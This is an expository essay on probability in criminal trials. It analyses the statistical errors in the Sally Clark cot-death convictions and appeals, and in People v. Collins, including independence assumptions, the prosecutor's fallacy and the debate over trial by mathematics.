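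Most of the remaining disagreement is about the chance of a second murder. If Sesardic's estimate of 1 in 10 is replaced with Hill's 1 in 128, and the fourfold increase and all of Sesardic's other inputs are kept, SIDS is about twice as likely as murder. The two explanations are equally likely when the chance of a second murder is about 1 in 65.

The CONI programme offers a rough check. If 10 per cent of recorded SIDS deaths were murders, about 640 of the 6,373 babies in Robert Carpenter's study were living with a parent who had already killed. If 1 in 10 of those babies had been murdered too, there would have been about 64 murders, while Hill's figure would give five. Only 57 babies in the study died from any cause, and Carpenter's team judged six of the deaths to be probable homicides. Even if all 20 deaths that Bacon and Hey called undetermined were also murders, the total would be 26,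 or about 1 in 25 of the 640.

Hill drew on data from this programme, so the close match is not independent support for his estimate. The later CONI cohort is a better test. Four of its 6,608 babies were victims of homicide or probable homicide. Hill's figure predicts about five, and Sesardic's about 66. Sesardic could reply that parents who have killed a baby avoid a programme that would bring health workers into their home. That is plausible, but his 1 in 10 fits the six probable homicides in Carpenter's study only if about nine in ten of those parents stayed away.

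You can also skip the separate estimates and count what happened to second babies. Carpenter's 18 second SIDS deaths and six probable homicides give a ratio of 3 to 1. In the worst case for the parents, where every undetermined death was a murder, there were 26 murders and 20 natural deaths, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. Doctors may have missed some murders, and few of these families were much like the Clarks, but it is hard to get a prior of 25 to 1 or even 6 to 1 from these counts.

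The calculation supports some suspicion after a second death. If SIDS is four times as likely in a family that has already had a SIDS death, each additional death multiplies the odds of murder by about 36 using Sesardic's figure and by about 3 using Hill's. Meadow's Law, a well-known rule of thumb, treats repeated deaths in a family as a sign of murder. An editor's note in Hill's *Multiple sudden infant deaths* (2004) traces the rule to two American pathologists, who gave a mother the benefit of the doubt after a second death but considered a third SIDS death impossible. They presented no data for this, and the calculation gives no reason to treat a third death as certain proof of murder when a second is not.

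### What the medical evidence adds

Joyce gave the medical evidence no weight. The only fact she included was that both children had died, which is certain under either explanation, so her likelihood ratio was 1. She thought the forensic evidence was "slim to nonexistent". Sesardic calls this a ridiculous misrepresentation of a trial that consisted mostly of medical evidence. Arguing that the evidence was weak requires examining it, which Joyce mostly didn't do.

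Sesardic takes his own list from the first appeal judgment. Besides the torn frenulum and the other disputed injuries, it includes damage to Harry's brain from lack of oxygen at least three hours before death. He adds that Clark gave inconsistent accounts of where one of the babies had been when he died. He also quotes the pathologist John Emery, who had tried resuscitation movements on infants' bodies and found it extremely difficult to break their ribs that way. Clark's lawyers accepted that there were "worrying and unusual features".

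He borrowed Dawid's likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of murder, though he thought it was too low. If 25 per cent of murdered babies have signs like these, a ratio of 5 would mean that 5 per cent of babies who die of SIDS have them too, and he doubted that so many do. Multiplying his odds of 25 to 1 by 5 gives 125 to 1, a probability of murder above 99 per cent.

That doubt would be reasonable if everyone agreed that the injuries were real. But the jury had a pathologist's reports of them, which could be mistaken whether or not there was a murder. Suppose that real signs of injury appear in 25 per cent of murders and 1 per cent of SIDS deaths, a likelihood ratio of 25, and that the pathologist mistakenly reports signs in 10 per cent of the cases that have none. He would then report them in 32.5 per cent of murders and 10.9 per cent of SIDS deaths, so the ratio for his report would be only about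 3. These numbers are invented, but the Court of Appeal found several reasons to doubt Williams's work, and a ratio of 5 may well be generous to the prosecution.

*Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty* (2026) describes a study that the Royal Statistical Society and the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health carried out after the Clark case. The two bodies considered an imaginary infant who arrives at hospital after a life-threatening episode with a nosebleed, and whose sibling had died of SIDS. They used a literature review and conditional probabilities to assess whether someone had abused the child. The answer was much more uncertain than expert advice or an informal reading of the research would suggest.

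Sesardic says he was summarising some of the prosecution's points, and a full calculation would also have to include the evidence in Clark's favour. The judges in 2003 found no evidence that anyone had noticed a suspicious injury while either boy was alive. The available evidence suggested that the babies were well cared for and loved. Such evidence is more probable if Clark was innocent, although some parents who kill also seem caring.

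The table shows how much the answer depends on the likelihood of repeat murder, even when the ratio for the medical evidence is fixed at 5. It assumes a fourfold recurrence of SIDS and uses Sesardic's figure of 10 per cent for hidden murders.

| Murder after murder | Prior odds | Odds with the medical evidence | Probability of two murders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Murder, 6 to 1 | Murder, 32 to 1 | 97% |
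| 1 in 25 | Murder, 2.6 to 1 | Murder, 13 to 1 | 93% |
| 1 in 128 | SIDS, 2 to 1 | Murder, 2.5 to 1 | 72% |

Nobody could be sure of guilt at a 72 per cent probability, and many people would hesitate at 93. Sesardic published his paper in 2007 but deliberately left out the bacterial results, because the statisticians he was criticising had written before those results became known. The omission is fair in a critique of their reasoning. He also says that he isn't arguing for Clark's guilt, so it would be a mistake to quote his 99 per cent as the probability that she killed her sons.

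### Explanations left out

All of these calculations compare two SIDS deaths with two murders. But if you allow each baby four possible causes of death (SIDS, an identifiable disease, an accident or a killing), there are 16 combinations, and the comparison covers only two of them.

One of the missing combinations is a murder and a SIDS death. The prosecution needed to prove only one murder for a murder conviction, so Probability and Risk's 2014 blog post *Sally Clark Revisited* argues for comparing two SIDS deaths with at least one murder. Under the assumptions of an expert the post does not name, this change reduces the odds in Clark's favour from 30:1 to about 5:2.

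Dawid's squared figures reproduce both results. Dividing 2.15 billion by 73 million gives odds of 30 to 1 against two murders. The chance of one SIDS death and one murder, in either order, is 2 × 1/8,543 × 1/46,392, or about 1 in 198 million. This combination is nearly 11 times as likely as two murders, and counting both on the prosecution's side lowers the odds against it to 5 to 2.

The correction is large because squaring the murder rate makes double murder implausibly rare. If murders recur within families, as Sesardic argues, mixed cases matter much less. With Hill's figure of 1 in 128 and the other assumptions in the last table, including mixed cases lowers the prior odds in favour of SIDS from 2:1 to 1.7:1.

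The Court of Appeal also said in 2003 that the 73 million figure encouraged jurors to consider the deaths together, although they had to return a separate verdict on each baby. The judges said the figure was "wholly irrelevant" if either death was not SIDS, whether it was natural or not. Most of the doctors at the trial had agreed that Harry's death was not a true SIDS case.

But the judges added that the chance that the other death was SIDS would then be 1 in 8,543. This is the prosecutor's fallacy again. 1 in 8,543 is the chance that a newborn baby in such a family will die of SIDS. Once a baby has died, the chance that SIDS was the cause depends on how common the other possible causes are. Dawid complained of "frankly questionable logic" in the judgment. He didn't identify the passage he meant, but the description fits this one.

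Joyce explicitly set aside the possibility that someone else had killed the children. The comparison also leaves out accidents, although Professor Berry had told the jury that an injury to Harry's spine, if there was one, could have been accidental. The omission of natural diseases is more serious. Joyce reports an estimate by Clark's supporters that about 50 British families a year lose a second child to natural causes of all kinds, but the cause is obvious in many of those cases.

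Each additional innocent explanation makes guilt less probable. Even a rare one can matter, because double murder is so rare. An explanation can also fit the medical evidence better than SIDS does. Bacteria and white blood cells in a baby's spinal fluid are unusual after either SIDS or smothering, but they are much less surprising if the baby died of an infection. None of the calculations by Dawid, Joyce, Hill or Sesardic included infection, the possibility that led the court to quash the convictions.

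## People v. Collins: six invented probabilities multiplied

Thirty-five years before Clark's trial, a prosecutor in Los Angeles multiplied six probabilities that he had made up. He told the jury that a randomly chosen couple had a 1 in 12 million chance of fitting the description of two robbers, and the jury convicted Malcolm and Janet Collins, who fitted it. Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction in *People v. Collins* (1968). The court explained what was wrong with the calculation, but the mathematical appendix to its opinion also contains a mistake.

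### The robbery

On the morning of 18 June 1964, Juanita Brooks was walking home from the shops along an alley in the San Pedro area. She used a cane and was pulling a basket of groceries with her purse on top. When she bent to pick up an empty carton, someone pushed her over. She looked up and saw a young blond woman in dark clothes running away, then found that her purse, which held $35 to $40, was gone.

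John Bass was watering his lawn at the end of the alley when he heard screaming. He saw a white woman with a dark blond ponytail run out and get into a yellow car. The car passed within six feet of him, and he saw that the driver was a black man with a beard and a moustache.

Four days later a police officer visited the Collinses. Janet was white and wore her dark blond hair in a ponytail, Malcolm was black, and a yellow Lincoln with an off-white top was parked outside. But the identifications were weak. Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen the driver. Bass identified Malcolm at the trial, but he had been unsure at a police line-up soon after the robbery, when Malcolm had no beard. Malcolm said he had shaved it off two weeks before the robbery, although there was testimony that he still had it the day after the robbery. Both witnesses remembered a woman in dark clothes, but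 the defence produced evidence that Janet had worn light ones.

The prosecution also had ordinary circumstantial evidence. Janet's employer said that Malcolm had collected her at about 11.30, around the time of the robbery, but the couple told the police it was 1 pm. The day after the robbery, someone paid $35 in traffic fines, and Malcolm had the receipts. He said the money came from gambling, and Janet said it came from her wages, which were at most $12 a week. When the police came to arrest them, Malcolm ran out of the back door and hid in a neighbour's closet.

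### The prosecutor's table

To strengthen the identifications, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor from a state college. The instructor explained the product rule using rolls of a die and acknowledged that it requires independent events. When the prosecutor asked whether he could give a probability for a car being yellow, the instructor said he couldn't.

So the prosecutor suggested the numbers himself. Fairley and Mosteller (1974), in *A Conversation About Collins*, reprint his list.

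| Characteristic | Probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called his figures "conservative estimates" and said the real chance of anyone else having every similarity was "something like one in a billion". That is more than 80 times smaller than the product, and he gave no reason for the difference.

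The trial judge let the jury hear all this as an illustration of how probabilities combine. The prosecutor invited the jurors to substitute their own estimates, but he also told them he had supplied mathematical proof of guilt. He dismissed the traditional idea of reasonable doubt as "hackneyed" and "trite", and said that life would be intolerable if juries never risked convicting an innocent person. The jurors took five ballots before convicting.

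### What the judges objected to

Justice Sullivan wrote for six of the seven judges, and Justice McComb dissented without giving a reason. Sullivan called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and warned that it must not cast a spell over jurors, but he did not want to ban it from court.

Sullivan's simplest objection was that the prosecutor had no evidence for any of the six numbers. Nobody had counted yellow cars or ponytails. He also doubted that anyone could gather suitable figures, because nobody could say which people and cars might have been at the scene.

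Fairley and Mosteller, two statisticians who wrote their article as a conversation with a lawyer, were more hopeful. The prosecutor could have asked the motor vehicle registry how many cars were yellow, or sent someone to count passers-by near the alley at 11.30 a.m. A count of 1,000 cars might not include any couple like the robbers, but it would show how often two or three of the characteristics occurred together. That might have put the probability between, say, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Those figures are only an example, but they suggest how imprecise an honest estimate would have been.

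The judges also pointed out that the witnesses might have been wrong. The driver might have worn a false beard, or the woman might have been a light-skinned black woman with bleached hair. Brooks could not say whether the woman she saw had a ponytail. A juror can weigh such doubts when deciding whether to believe a witness, but the 1 in 12 million figure does not account for them.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If there was a 1 in 10 chance that the description was wrong in some random way, the Collinses would be a little less likely to fit it if guilty, and the likelihood ratio would fall by only a tenth. An error that made the description more like the people already under arrest would be far more serious. If that happened in even 1 in 100 cases with innocent defendants, the likelihood ratio could not be much above 100, however rare the characteristics were.

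The prosecutor's list shows signs of this. Bass had described a yellow car, and the list has a "partly yellow" one, like the Collinses' Lincoln. It leaves out the dark clothes, which did not match Janet. Fairley and Mosteller quote another commentator's remark that the list described the defendants better than it described the established facts about the robbers.

### Moustaches and mixed couples

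The judges next objected that the prosecution had offered no proof that the six characteristics were independent, and some obviously weren't. If 1 man in 10 is black and bearded, and 1 man in 4 has a moustache, the product rule gives 1 in 40 as the proportion of men who are black and have both a beard and a moustache. But if bearded men nearly always have moustaches, the true figure is nearly 1 in 10, as the law professor Laurence Tribe pointed out in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). Without the factor of 1/4, the prosecution's 1 in 12 million becomes 1 in 3 million. If only nine in ten bearded men have moustaches, it becomes about 1 in 3.3 million.

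The last factor seems to be an even worse case of double counting. If the man is black and the blond woman is white, the couple must be interracial, so it is tempting to drop the 1/1,000 as well, which would leave 1 in 3,000.

But dropping the interracial-couple factor is also a mistake, because the other factors don't account for how often black men and white women are couples. Fairley and Mosteller guessed that about 2 per cent of the population were black men with beards, or about 1 man in 25. If couples formed without regard to race and 1 woman in 3 was blond, 1 couple in 75 would consist of a bearded black man and a blond woman. But the prosecutor put all interracial couples at 1 in 1,000, so if the blond woman was white, such couples could be no more common than that. If 1 in 10 interracial couples included a bearded black man, and 1 in 3 of those included a blond woman, the figure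 would be 1 in 30,000.

The combination is therefore 400 times rarer than the product rule suggests. Beards and moustaches go together, so multiplying their frequencies makes the combination look too rare. Multiplying the frequencies of black men and white women has the opposite effect, because in 1964 they seldom formed couples. Since the list contains both kinds of dependence, knowing only that the factors are dependent would not tell you whether the final answer is too high or too low.

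Fairley and Mosteller used this point to interpret the prosecutor's figures charitably, reading the list from the bottom up and applying the chain rule. Perhaps 1 couple in 1,000 was interracial, 1 in 10 of those included a bearded black man, 1 in 3 of those included a blond woman, and so on. The product is still 1 in 12 million, but it no longer requires the traits to be independent.

This reading better explains the 1/10 for a bearded black man. Black people made up 10 or 12 per cent of the population, so 1 man in 10 could be a bearded black man only if nearly every black man had a beard. Fairley and Mosteller also cite a calculation by Charles Kingston, who revised the list to remove the overlaps, made explicit assumptions about the remaining dependence, and got close to 1 in 12 million.

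However, the 1/4 for the moustache is too low even if the figures are read as conditional probabilities. It would then have to be the proportion of bearded men who also have moustaches, which should be close to 1. With that correction, the product is about 1 in 3 million. Nobody knows whether the prosecutor had conditional probabilities in mind, and he had no evidence for those either.

### How many couples would match?

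Finally, the judges objected that even a correct figure would give only the chance that a random couple matched the description, and the jury could not use it to determine which of the matching couples had robbed Brooks. The prosecutor had committed the prosecutor's fallacy by treating 1 in 12 million as the chance that the Collinses were innocent. In an appendix, Sullivan tried to show how many matching couples there might be.

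Let p be the probability that a random couple matches, and N the number of couples who might have been at the scene. If couples match independently of each other, then:

P(no couple matches) = (1 − p)^N

P(exactly one matches) = N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1)

Suppose the probability p that a random couple matches is 1 in 12 million, and the number of couples N is 12 million. The probability that no couple matches and the probability that exactly one does are then both very close to 1/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 36.8 per cent each. The remaining 26.4 per cent is the chance that two or more couples match.

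Among 1,000 hypothetical cities with 12 million couples each, about 368 would have no matching couple, 368 would have one, and 264 would have more than one. Witnesses had seen a matching couple in Los Angeles, so the judges excluded the cities with none. That leaves 632 cities, of which 42 per cent would have more than one matching couple. The exact value is (e − 2)/(e − 1), which the judges gave as approximately 41 per cent.

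That answers a slightly different question from the one in the case. The appendix conditions on at least one couple matching, without specifying which, but then identifies this couple as "the one seen by the witnesses". If you know that a particular couple matches, you have learned nothing about the others, and each of them still has a 1 in 12 million chance of matching. The probability that at least one of the others matches is then 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

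The same thing happens when you toss two coins. If you know only that at least one landed heads, the chance that both did is 1/3, but if you know that the first landed heads, the chance is 1/2. The judges had understated their own argument. *Decisions*, Time's news report on the ruling, showed the confusion by saying that the Collinses demonstrably existed and then giving the 41 per cent figure.

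Neither number is the probability that the Collinses were innocent. Another matching couple somewhere in the city might have had nothing to do with the robbery. To get a probability of innocence, suppose that each of the 12 million couples was equally likely to be guilty before anyone considered the description. The prior odds that the Collinses did it are 1 to about 12 million. They are certain to match if they are guilty and have a 1 in 12 million chance of matching if they aren't, so the likelihood ratio is 12 million and the odds become even. The chance that they are innocent is 50 per cent, before the jury considers the traffic fines or anything else. (It would be about 37 per cent if the police had checked couples at random until they found one that matched.)

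All of these answers depend on N, and Fairley and Mosteller objected that the judges had called N impossible to determine but then set it to 12 million to get their best-known number. A probability of 1 in 12 million does not require 12 million couples, just as a particular sequence of ten coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024 even if you toss the coin only ten times. Twelve million separate couples would need 24 million people, more than lived in California, although the judges noted that one person could belong to several possible couples.

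The table keeps p at 1 in 12 million and changes only the number of couples.

| Possible couples | More than one match, given at least one | Another match, given that the guilty couple matches | Chance that a matching couple is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 million | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| 12 million | 42% | 63% | 50% |
| 24 million | 69% | 86% | 67% |

In a population of 250,000 couples, the prosecutor's figure would have been strong evidence if it had been right. Tribe used 24 million couples and said you could expect two to match, so either one would have about a 1 in 2 chance of being innocent. That chance is too low if the guilty couple is certain to match, because you would then expect two more matches among the other couples.

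Leaving out the moustache raises p to 1 in 3 million. Among 12 million couples, about four innocent couples would then match, so a matching couple would have an 80 per cent chance of being innocent. If p were as high as 1 in 25,000, a second match would be almost certain even among 250,000 couples.

### The argument over trial by mathematics

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley proposed that experts should help jurors use such figures properly. In their example, someone finds a woman's body in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and a palm print on the knife matches his. Such prints occur in 1 person in 1,000. Each juror would estimate the probability of guilt from the rest of the evidence, and an expert would show a table of how the print should change that estimate. An estimate of 25 per cent would rise to 99.7 per cent, and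 one of 1 per cent would rise to 91 per cent.

The method guards against the prosecutor's mistake, because the rarity of the print has a different effect on jurors with different starting points. Tribe nevertheless attacked it at length. As a law clerk at the California Supreme Court, he had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion, which he did not disclose until 2004. Fisher recounts the case in *Green Felt Jungle* (2006).

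Tribe argued that jurors would pay too much attention to whatever they could count. The palm-print calculation assumes that the boyfriend would certainly leave a print if he was guilty, and that a matching print could be on the knife only by coincidence if he was innocent. But a killer might wear gloves, and someone might frame the boyfriend by using his knife. If a guilty man has a 10 per cent chance of leaving no usable print, and an innocent one has a 10 per cent chance of being framed, the probability of guilt falls from 99.7 per cent to 75 per cent.

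He also warned that jurors could not simply multiply the likelihood ratios for separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a robbery lasted 15 minutes and took place between 3.00 and 3.30 in the morning. One witness saw the suspect in a car half a mile away at 3.10, and another saw him there at 3.20. Each sighting looks suspicious on its own, but together they clear him, because he had only 10 minutes before the first sighting, 10 minutes between the two and 10 minutes after the second. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios as if the sightings were independent would make him look more guilty.

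These are good reasons not to trust a partial calculation, but they do not show that jurors do better without one. Jurors who rely on intuition can also overlook the possibility of a frame-up, and Tribe needed the formula to show how much that possibility mattered. He acknowledged this in a footnote, saying that he objected to the formal use of mathematics at trial, not to mathematical analysis itself.

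Some of Tribe's other objections would remain even if the calculations were perfect. Jurors asked for a starting probability would have to estimate the chance of guilt before they had considered the whole defence. They might treat the charge as evidence, then count the facts behind it again when witnesses described them. A jury that convicted at a 95 per cent probability of guilt would be openly accepting a 1 in 20 chance that the defendant was innocent. Tribe thought a trial should express respect for the accused as well as find the truth, and that announcing such a risk would damage that respect.

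He did not want a complete ban. He was inclined to let defendants use frequencies to create a reasonable doubt, for example by showing that a supposedly unique match was fairly common. He thought there was a persuasive case for letting the prosecution reply with numbers of its own if a defendant did so.

The two sides also disagreed about how jurors would react. Tribe feared the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers, while Finkelstein and Fairley thought jurors would give statistics too little weight. This can be tested, but Thompson and Schumann (1987) found that no study had directly examined how people evaluate the frequency of a matching characteristic. By then, most American jurisdictions were admitting such evidence.

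Judges had not settled on a consistent approach either. Kaye (2007) says in *Revisiting Dreyfus* that some courts tried to exclude nearly all quantitative estimates, others invented complicated rules, and others accepted the numbers uncritically. In 1915 New York's highest court rejected a 1 in 4 billion figure about a typewriter, partly because it thought probabilities applied only to future events. Tribe rightly dismissed that reason, since people can also be uncertain about the past.

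In a New Hampshire case, an expert compared 40 pairs of particles from a victim's clothes and a suspect's belongings, and 27 pairs matched. He gave each match a probability of 1/10 and multiplied the 27 probabilities together, ignoring the 13 pairs that did not match. The chance of at least 27 matches in 40 attempts is billions of times greater than his answer. He also conceded that the particles might not have been wholly independent. Unlike the court in Collins, the state's supreme court upheld the use of his evidence in 1969.

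More recent writers have viewed the use of numbers in court more favorably. LLRX's *Calculating Justice* (2013) quotes two mathematicians who replied to Tribe in the New York Times that courts could not abandon mathematics, because forensic science depends on it. They wanted judges to ensure that the reasoning was sound.

Crump (2024), in *The New People v. Collins*, goes further and argues that the judges' reasoning was wrong by today's standards, even if their decision is defensible. He says they described the prosecutor's evidence and argument one-sidedly. He also says they should have weighed the value of the calculation against its tendency to mislead, as Rule 403 of the American rules of evidence requires. He rejects the complaint that mathematics could not prove guilt by itself, and argues that no single piece of evidence has to prove the whole case.

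Crump is right about that complaint. A fingerprint doesn't prove a whole case either, and Tribe had already made much the same point. But the prosecutor had told the jurors that his mathematics did prove guilt, so the judges had good reason to explain why it couldn't. Weighing benefits against risks would probably not have saved the calculation, because six guesses multiplied without any evidence of how they were related had almost no value.

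### Collins and Clark

Meadow's starting figure of 1 in 8,543 was much better than the prosecutor's numbers. It came from real data, so Dawid could estimate its sampling error, whereas the prosecutor had no sample from which to estimate the error in his 1/10 for ponytails.

Neither prosecution proved that the probabilities it multiplied were independent. The Los Angeles instructor at least acknowledged that multiplying them required independence, which Meadow did not mention when he squared his figure. The California judges treated independence as something the prosecution had to prove. By that standard, the jury should not have heard Meadow's squared figure without supporting evidence, even if cot deaths had later turned out to be independent. If Meadow had medical reasons for assuming independence, as Sesardic suggests, he would have had to give them.

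Someone certainly robbed Brooks, so if the Collinses were innocent, another couple was guilty, and the jury needed to know how many other couples fitted the description. In Clark's case, however, there might have been no crime, so counting similar families would not have helped the jury.

The California judges thought the case against Malcolm Collins was close, citing the jury's five ballots, and held that he was entitled to a new trial. The judges at Clark's first appeal, however, upheld her convictions despite the statistical error.

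## How the courts and the Royal Statistical Society responded

Clark's barrister did not object when Meadow gave the figure of 1 in 73 million, so the trial judge never ruled on whether the jury should hear it. Appeal judges and the Royal Statistical Society examined the figure only after the jury had convicted her.

### The judge's warning

Mr Bevan challenged the figure in cross-examination, but one of the answers made matters worse. *I was quoting the statistics, I wasn't pretending to be a statisitcian*, a commentary on CAUSEweb, a website for statistics teachers, quotes Meadow as putting "the chance of the children dying naturally in these circumstances" at 1 in 73 million. His calculation covered only SIDS, not every kind of natural death. A juror could also take those words to mean the chance that these two boys had died naturally, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Meadow may have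 meant only that such pairs of deaths are rare, but a juror could easily miss the difference in a long answer about racehorses.

Professor Berry later told the jury that the squaring was not legitimate. The judge, Mr Justice Harrison, cautioned the jurors that however compelling they found the statistics, "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". He also reminded them that one SIDS death in a family did not rule out another.

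This was good advice, but Harrison did not tell the jurors that the squaring was valid only if the deaths were independent, or that 1 in 73 million was not the chance that Clark was innocent. A juror could have followed his warning by also requiring some medical evidence, and still believed that the odds against two natural deaths were 73 million to one.

### The first appeal

Clark's lawyers put forward five grounds of appeal at a hearing in July 2000. Under Ground 3(a) they argued that Meadow's calculation was wrong and that Harrison should have warned the jury about the prosecutor's fallacy. Dawid and Ian Evett, of the Forensic Science Service, wrote reports for the defence. The judges read both reports but did not hear either man in person.

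The Independent reported that the defence put the true figure closer to 1 in 8,500. That makes sense only as the rate for a single SIDS death in a family like the Clarks. If it were the chance of two, a second death would be certain to follow a first. The defence had much stronger evidence from the Foundation for the Study of Infant Deaths that a double cot death happened in Britain about once every 18 months, not once a century as Meadow had told the jury.

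The judges accepted some of these criticisms. They thought that Harrison should have dismissed the 73 million figure as a "distraction" and, according to LCCSA, that he had wrongly followed the Crown's approach to the rarity of double deaths. But they did not think the mistake had mattered. According to CAUSEweb, they reasoned that the problem with the calculation was already known, and that the important point was that two SIDS deaths in a family are unusual. In their view, if the defence had raised its points at the trial, the most it could have expected was a direction that only the general rarity of such deaths mattered, not the "precise degree of probability".

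The appeal judges dealt with the prosecutor's fallacy even more briefly. They wrote that Evett had made "the obvious point" that the CESDI table could not show whether Clark was guilty. But some newspapers had missed this point and reported 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were accidental, so jurors could have made the same mistake.

The judges' argument about rarity is also weak, because two murders in a family are rare too. To decide which explanation is more likely, a jury needs the "precise degree of probability" that the judges thought unnecessary. Suppose a juror calculated odds of 9 to 1 in favour of murder, using Meadow's figure for two SIDS deaths and accurate figures for everything else. If two SIDS deaths are four times as likely as Meadow said, the odds fall to 9 to 4, and the probability of murder drops from 90 per cent to 69 per cent.

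The judges upheld the convictions because they considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming. The Herald reported that they had concluded the statistics were of minimal significance in the trial as a whole and could not have misled the jury.

### The Royal Statistical Society's objections

A year later, in October 2001, the Royal Statistical Society (2001) issued a public statement about the case. Sesardic notes that a Fellow of the Society involved in the campaign to clear Clark had asked it to consider making one. The Society's president, Peter Green, followed up in January 2002 with a letter to the Lord Chancellor, the minister then responsible for the courts.

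The Society's main objection was that squaring the probability of one SIDS death is valid only if SIDS deaths within a family are independent, and nobody at the trial had established this from data. It also said there were "very strong a priori reasons" to expect the assumption to be false, because families might share unknown genetic or environmental risks. In the Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Green left out the words "a priori" but gave the same reasons and no data.

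Sesardic objected that the Society had accused a paediatrician of straying into statistics when it had itself issued a "rather dogmatic and ill-informed pronouncement" about paediatrics. He wrote that it had never considered that Meadow might have had medical grounds for treating the deaths as independent. He also argued that people repeated the Society's medical claim without checking it because they trusted the Society on statistics. His example was a British Academy lecture in which the Governor of the Bank of England said there was no scientific evidence for independence.

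He is right about how the Society argued. Several teams had already published recurrence ratios above 1, and it could have cited them. But his criticism does not affect the Society's main objection, which is that anyone who multiplies two probabilities as if they were independent needs a reason to assume they are. A statistician can point this out without knowing anything about cot death. The Society's guess about the facts has also held up well, since later studies suggest that one SIDS death makes another about four times as likely in families generally.

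The Society also said the error was likely to be very large and in one direction, which Green described as "almost certainly" against the defendant. Sesardic disputed both points, citing the extra care that bereaved parents take and his own corrected probability of 1 in 18 million. The Society had suggested that the true figure might be "very much less incriminating", but Sesardic doubted that his was.

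The Society was probably right about the direction of the error caused by assuming independence, though sampling error could have made the rate for a single death too high or too low. The size of the error is harder to judge. If assuming independence understated the probability of two deaths in families like the Clarks by a factor of between 2 and 4, "very large" is an exaggeration, although a fourfold error is enough to turn even odds into an 80 per cent probability. A rare but powerful hidden factor would have made the error much larger, but the Society had no evidence that one existed.

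Green, like Dawid, criticised the CESDI researchers' "double use of data" both to choose the risk factors and to calculate the rates, a point that was not in the public statement. This probably made families with none of the factors look safer than they were, so it too would have worked against Clark, though nobody has measured the size of the effect.

Green also criticised the Court of Appeal in his letter. He objected that the judges had recognised flaws in the calculation but still seemed to accept that it established the rarity of double SIDS. They had repeated Meadow's "once every hundred years" without noticing that he had applied a rate for some families to all families. Green was also concerned that they had not thought it necessary to examine the statistical experts in person.

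The Society explained the prosecutor's fallacy, a misreading of what the figure meant, and said the jury should have compared the two explanations, SIDS and murder. Green thought two murders might well be even less likely than two SIDS deaths, but he gave no figures. The Society's comparison also left out other natural causes, including the infection that became central to the second appeal.

Finally, the Society urged the courts to allow only "appropriately qualified statistical experts" to present statistical evidence. Judges had already set guidelines for DNA evidence after similar mistakes, and the Society wanted the same care taken with other kinds of frequency. A statistician in the witness box would probably have told the jury that the figure of 1 in 73 million assumed the two deaths were independent. But the statistician would have needed help from people who study cot deaths to say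 whether they run in families, so the court needed both kinds of expert. A statistical qualification alone would not have guaranteed a clear explanation either. The CESDI report's team included a statistician, but the report still printed the squared figure next to a passage that Dawid found misleading.

### The second appeal

When the case returned to the Court of Appeal in January 2003, Clark's lawyers relied mainly on the undisclosed laboratory results. Their other main argument concerned the statistics. The judges heard only brief argument and no evidence about the figure, but they discussed it at the end of their judgment, *R v Clark* (2003), and criticized it much more harshly than their predecessors had.

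The appeal judges first asked whether the statistics could help the jury at all, a question nobody had raised at the trial. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that cot deaths are rare and that two are rarer still, and a rate of 1 in 8,543 cannot show whether a particular death was a cot death. The judges thought that giving the jury the figure of 1 in 73 million, together with "once every hundred years", amounted to saying that "one could be just about sure that this was a case of murder" without considering anything else. They wrote that if the defence had objected, the wisest course would have been to exclude the evidence altogether.

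They also thought it very likely that the figure was badly wrong. (They wrote that it "grossly overstates the chance" of two unexplained natural deaths, but they must have meant the rarity.) One of their arguments concerned CONI, the programme that had supported the Clarks after Christopher's death. If the chance of two cot deaths was really 1 in 73 million, they reasoned, CONI was "effectively wasted effort", because it guarded against a negligible risk.

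This argument uses the wrong probability. Parents join CONI after losing a baby, so the relevant figure is the chance of a second death given the first. Even if the deaths were independent, that would be 1 in 8,543 for a low-risk family and about 1 in 1,300 for families in general. At the general rate, about five of the 6,373 babies in the programme's first large follow-up would have died of SIDS, so the risk would not be negligible. The judges would have had a stronger argument if they had said that a special programme for bereaved families makes most sense if those families face a higher risk than others. That suggests the programme's founders believed the risk was higher, but it isn't evidence that they were right.

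The judges concluded that the statistic would probably have been a "quite distinct basis" for allowing the appeal, and this conclusion does not depend on the CONI argument. They thought the court in 2000 would clearly have felt obliged to allow the appeal if it had not considered the other evidence overwhelming. That court had not known about the bacteria. Once the medical evidence was no longer overwhelming, nobody could safely say the jury would have convicted without the statistic.

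This account of the first appeal is hard to reconcile with the earlier judges' view that the statistics had minimal significance and could not have misled anyone. If they meant that literally, they would have rejected Ground 3(a) regardless of the strength of the other evidence. The judges in 2003 may have been generous to their colleagues.

### Did the figure sway the jury?

Helen Joyce had no doubt that the figure influenced the jury. She wrote in Plus Magazine in 2002 that Clark was in prison because the prosecution argued, and the jury accepted, that lightning does not strike twice. Green found it "difficult to believe" that a number with such a dramatic effect on press coverage had not also influenced the jurors. The Court of Appeal was more cautious in 2003. The judges said that nobody would ever know what effect the figure had, but they suspected that it and the "graphic" comparison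 with the Grand National might have had a major one, despite Harrison's efforts to play down the figure.

There is no direct evidence of how the figure affected the jury, because English law forbids jurors to reveal what they discussed. But the figure was simple and easy to remember, it came from an eminent paediatrician, and the jury heard it twice. The doctors, meanwhile, disagreed about bruises, ribs and old blood in the lungs. A juror who couldn't decide between them might well have relied on the figure.

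However, there are signs that the jurors did not convict on the statistic alone. They asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, and then why Professor David had analysed Christopher's blood but not Harry's. They would have had little reason to ask if they thought the statistic had settled the case. Two of the twelve also refused to convict despite hearing the figure. Most of the doctors agreed that Harry's death was not true SIDS, which gave jurors a medical reason to suspect murder whatever they thought of the statistics.

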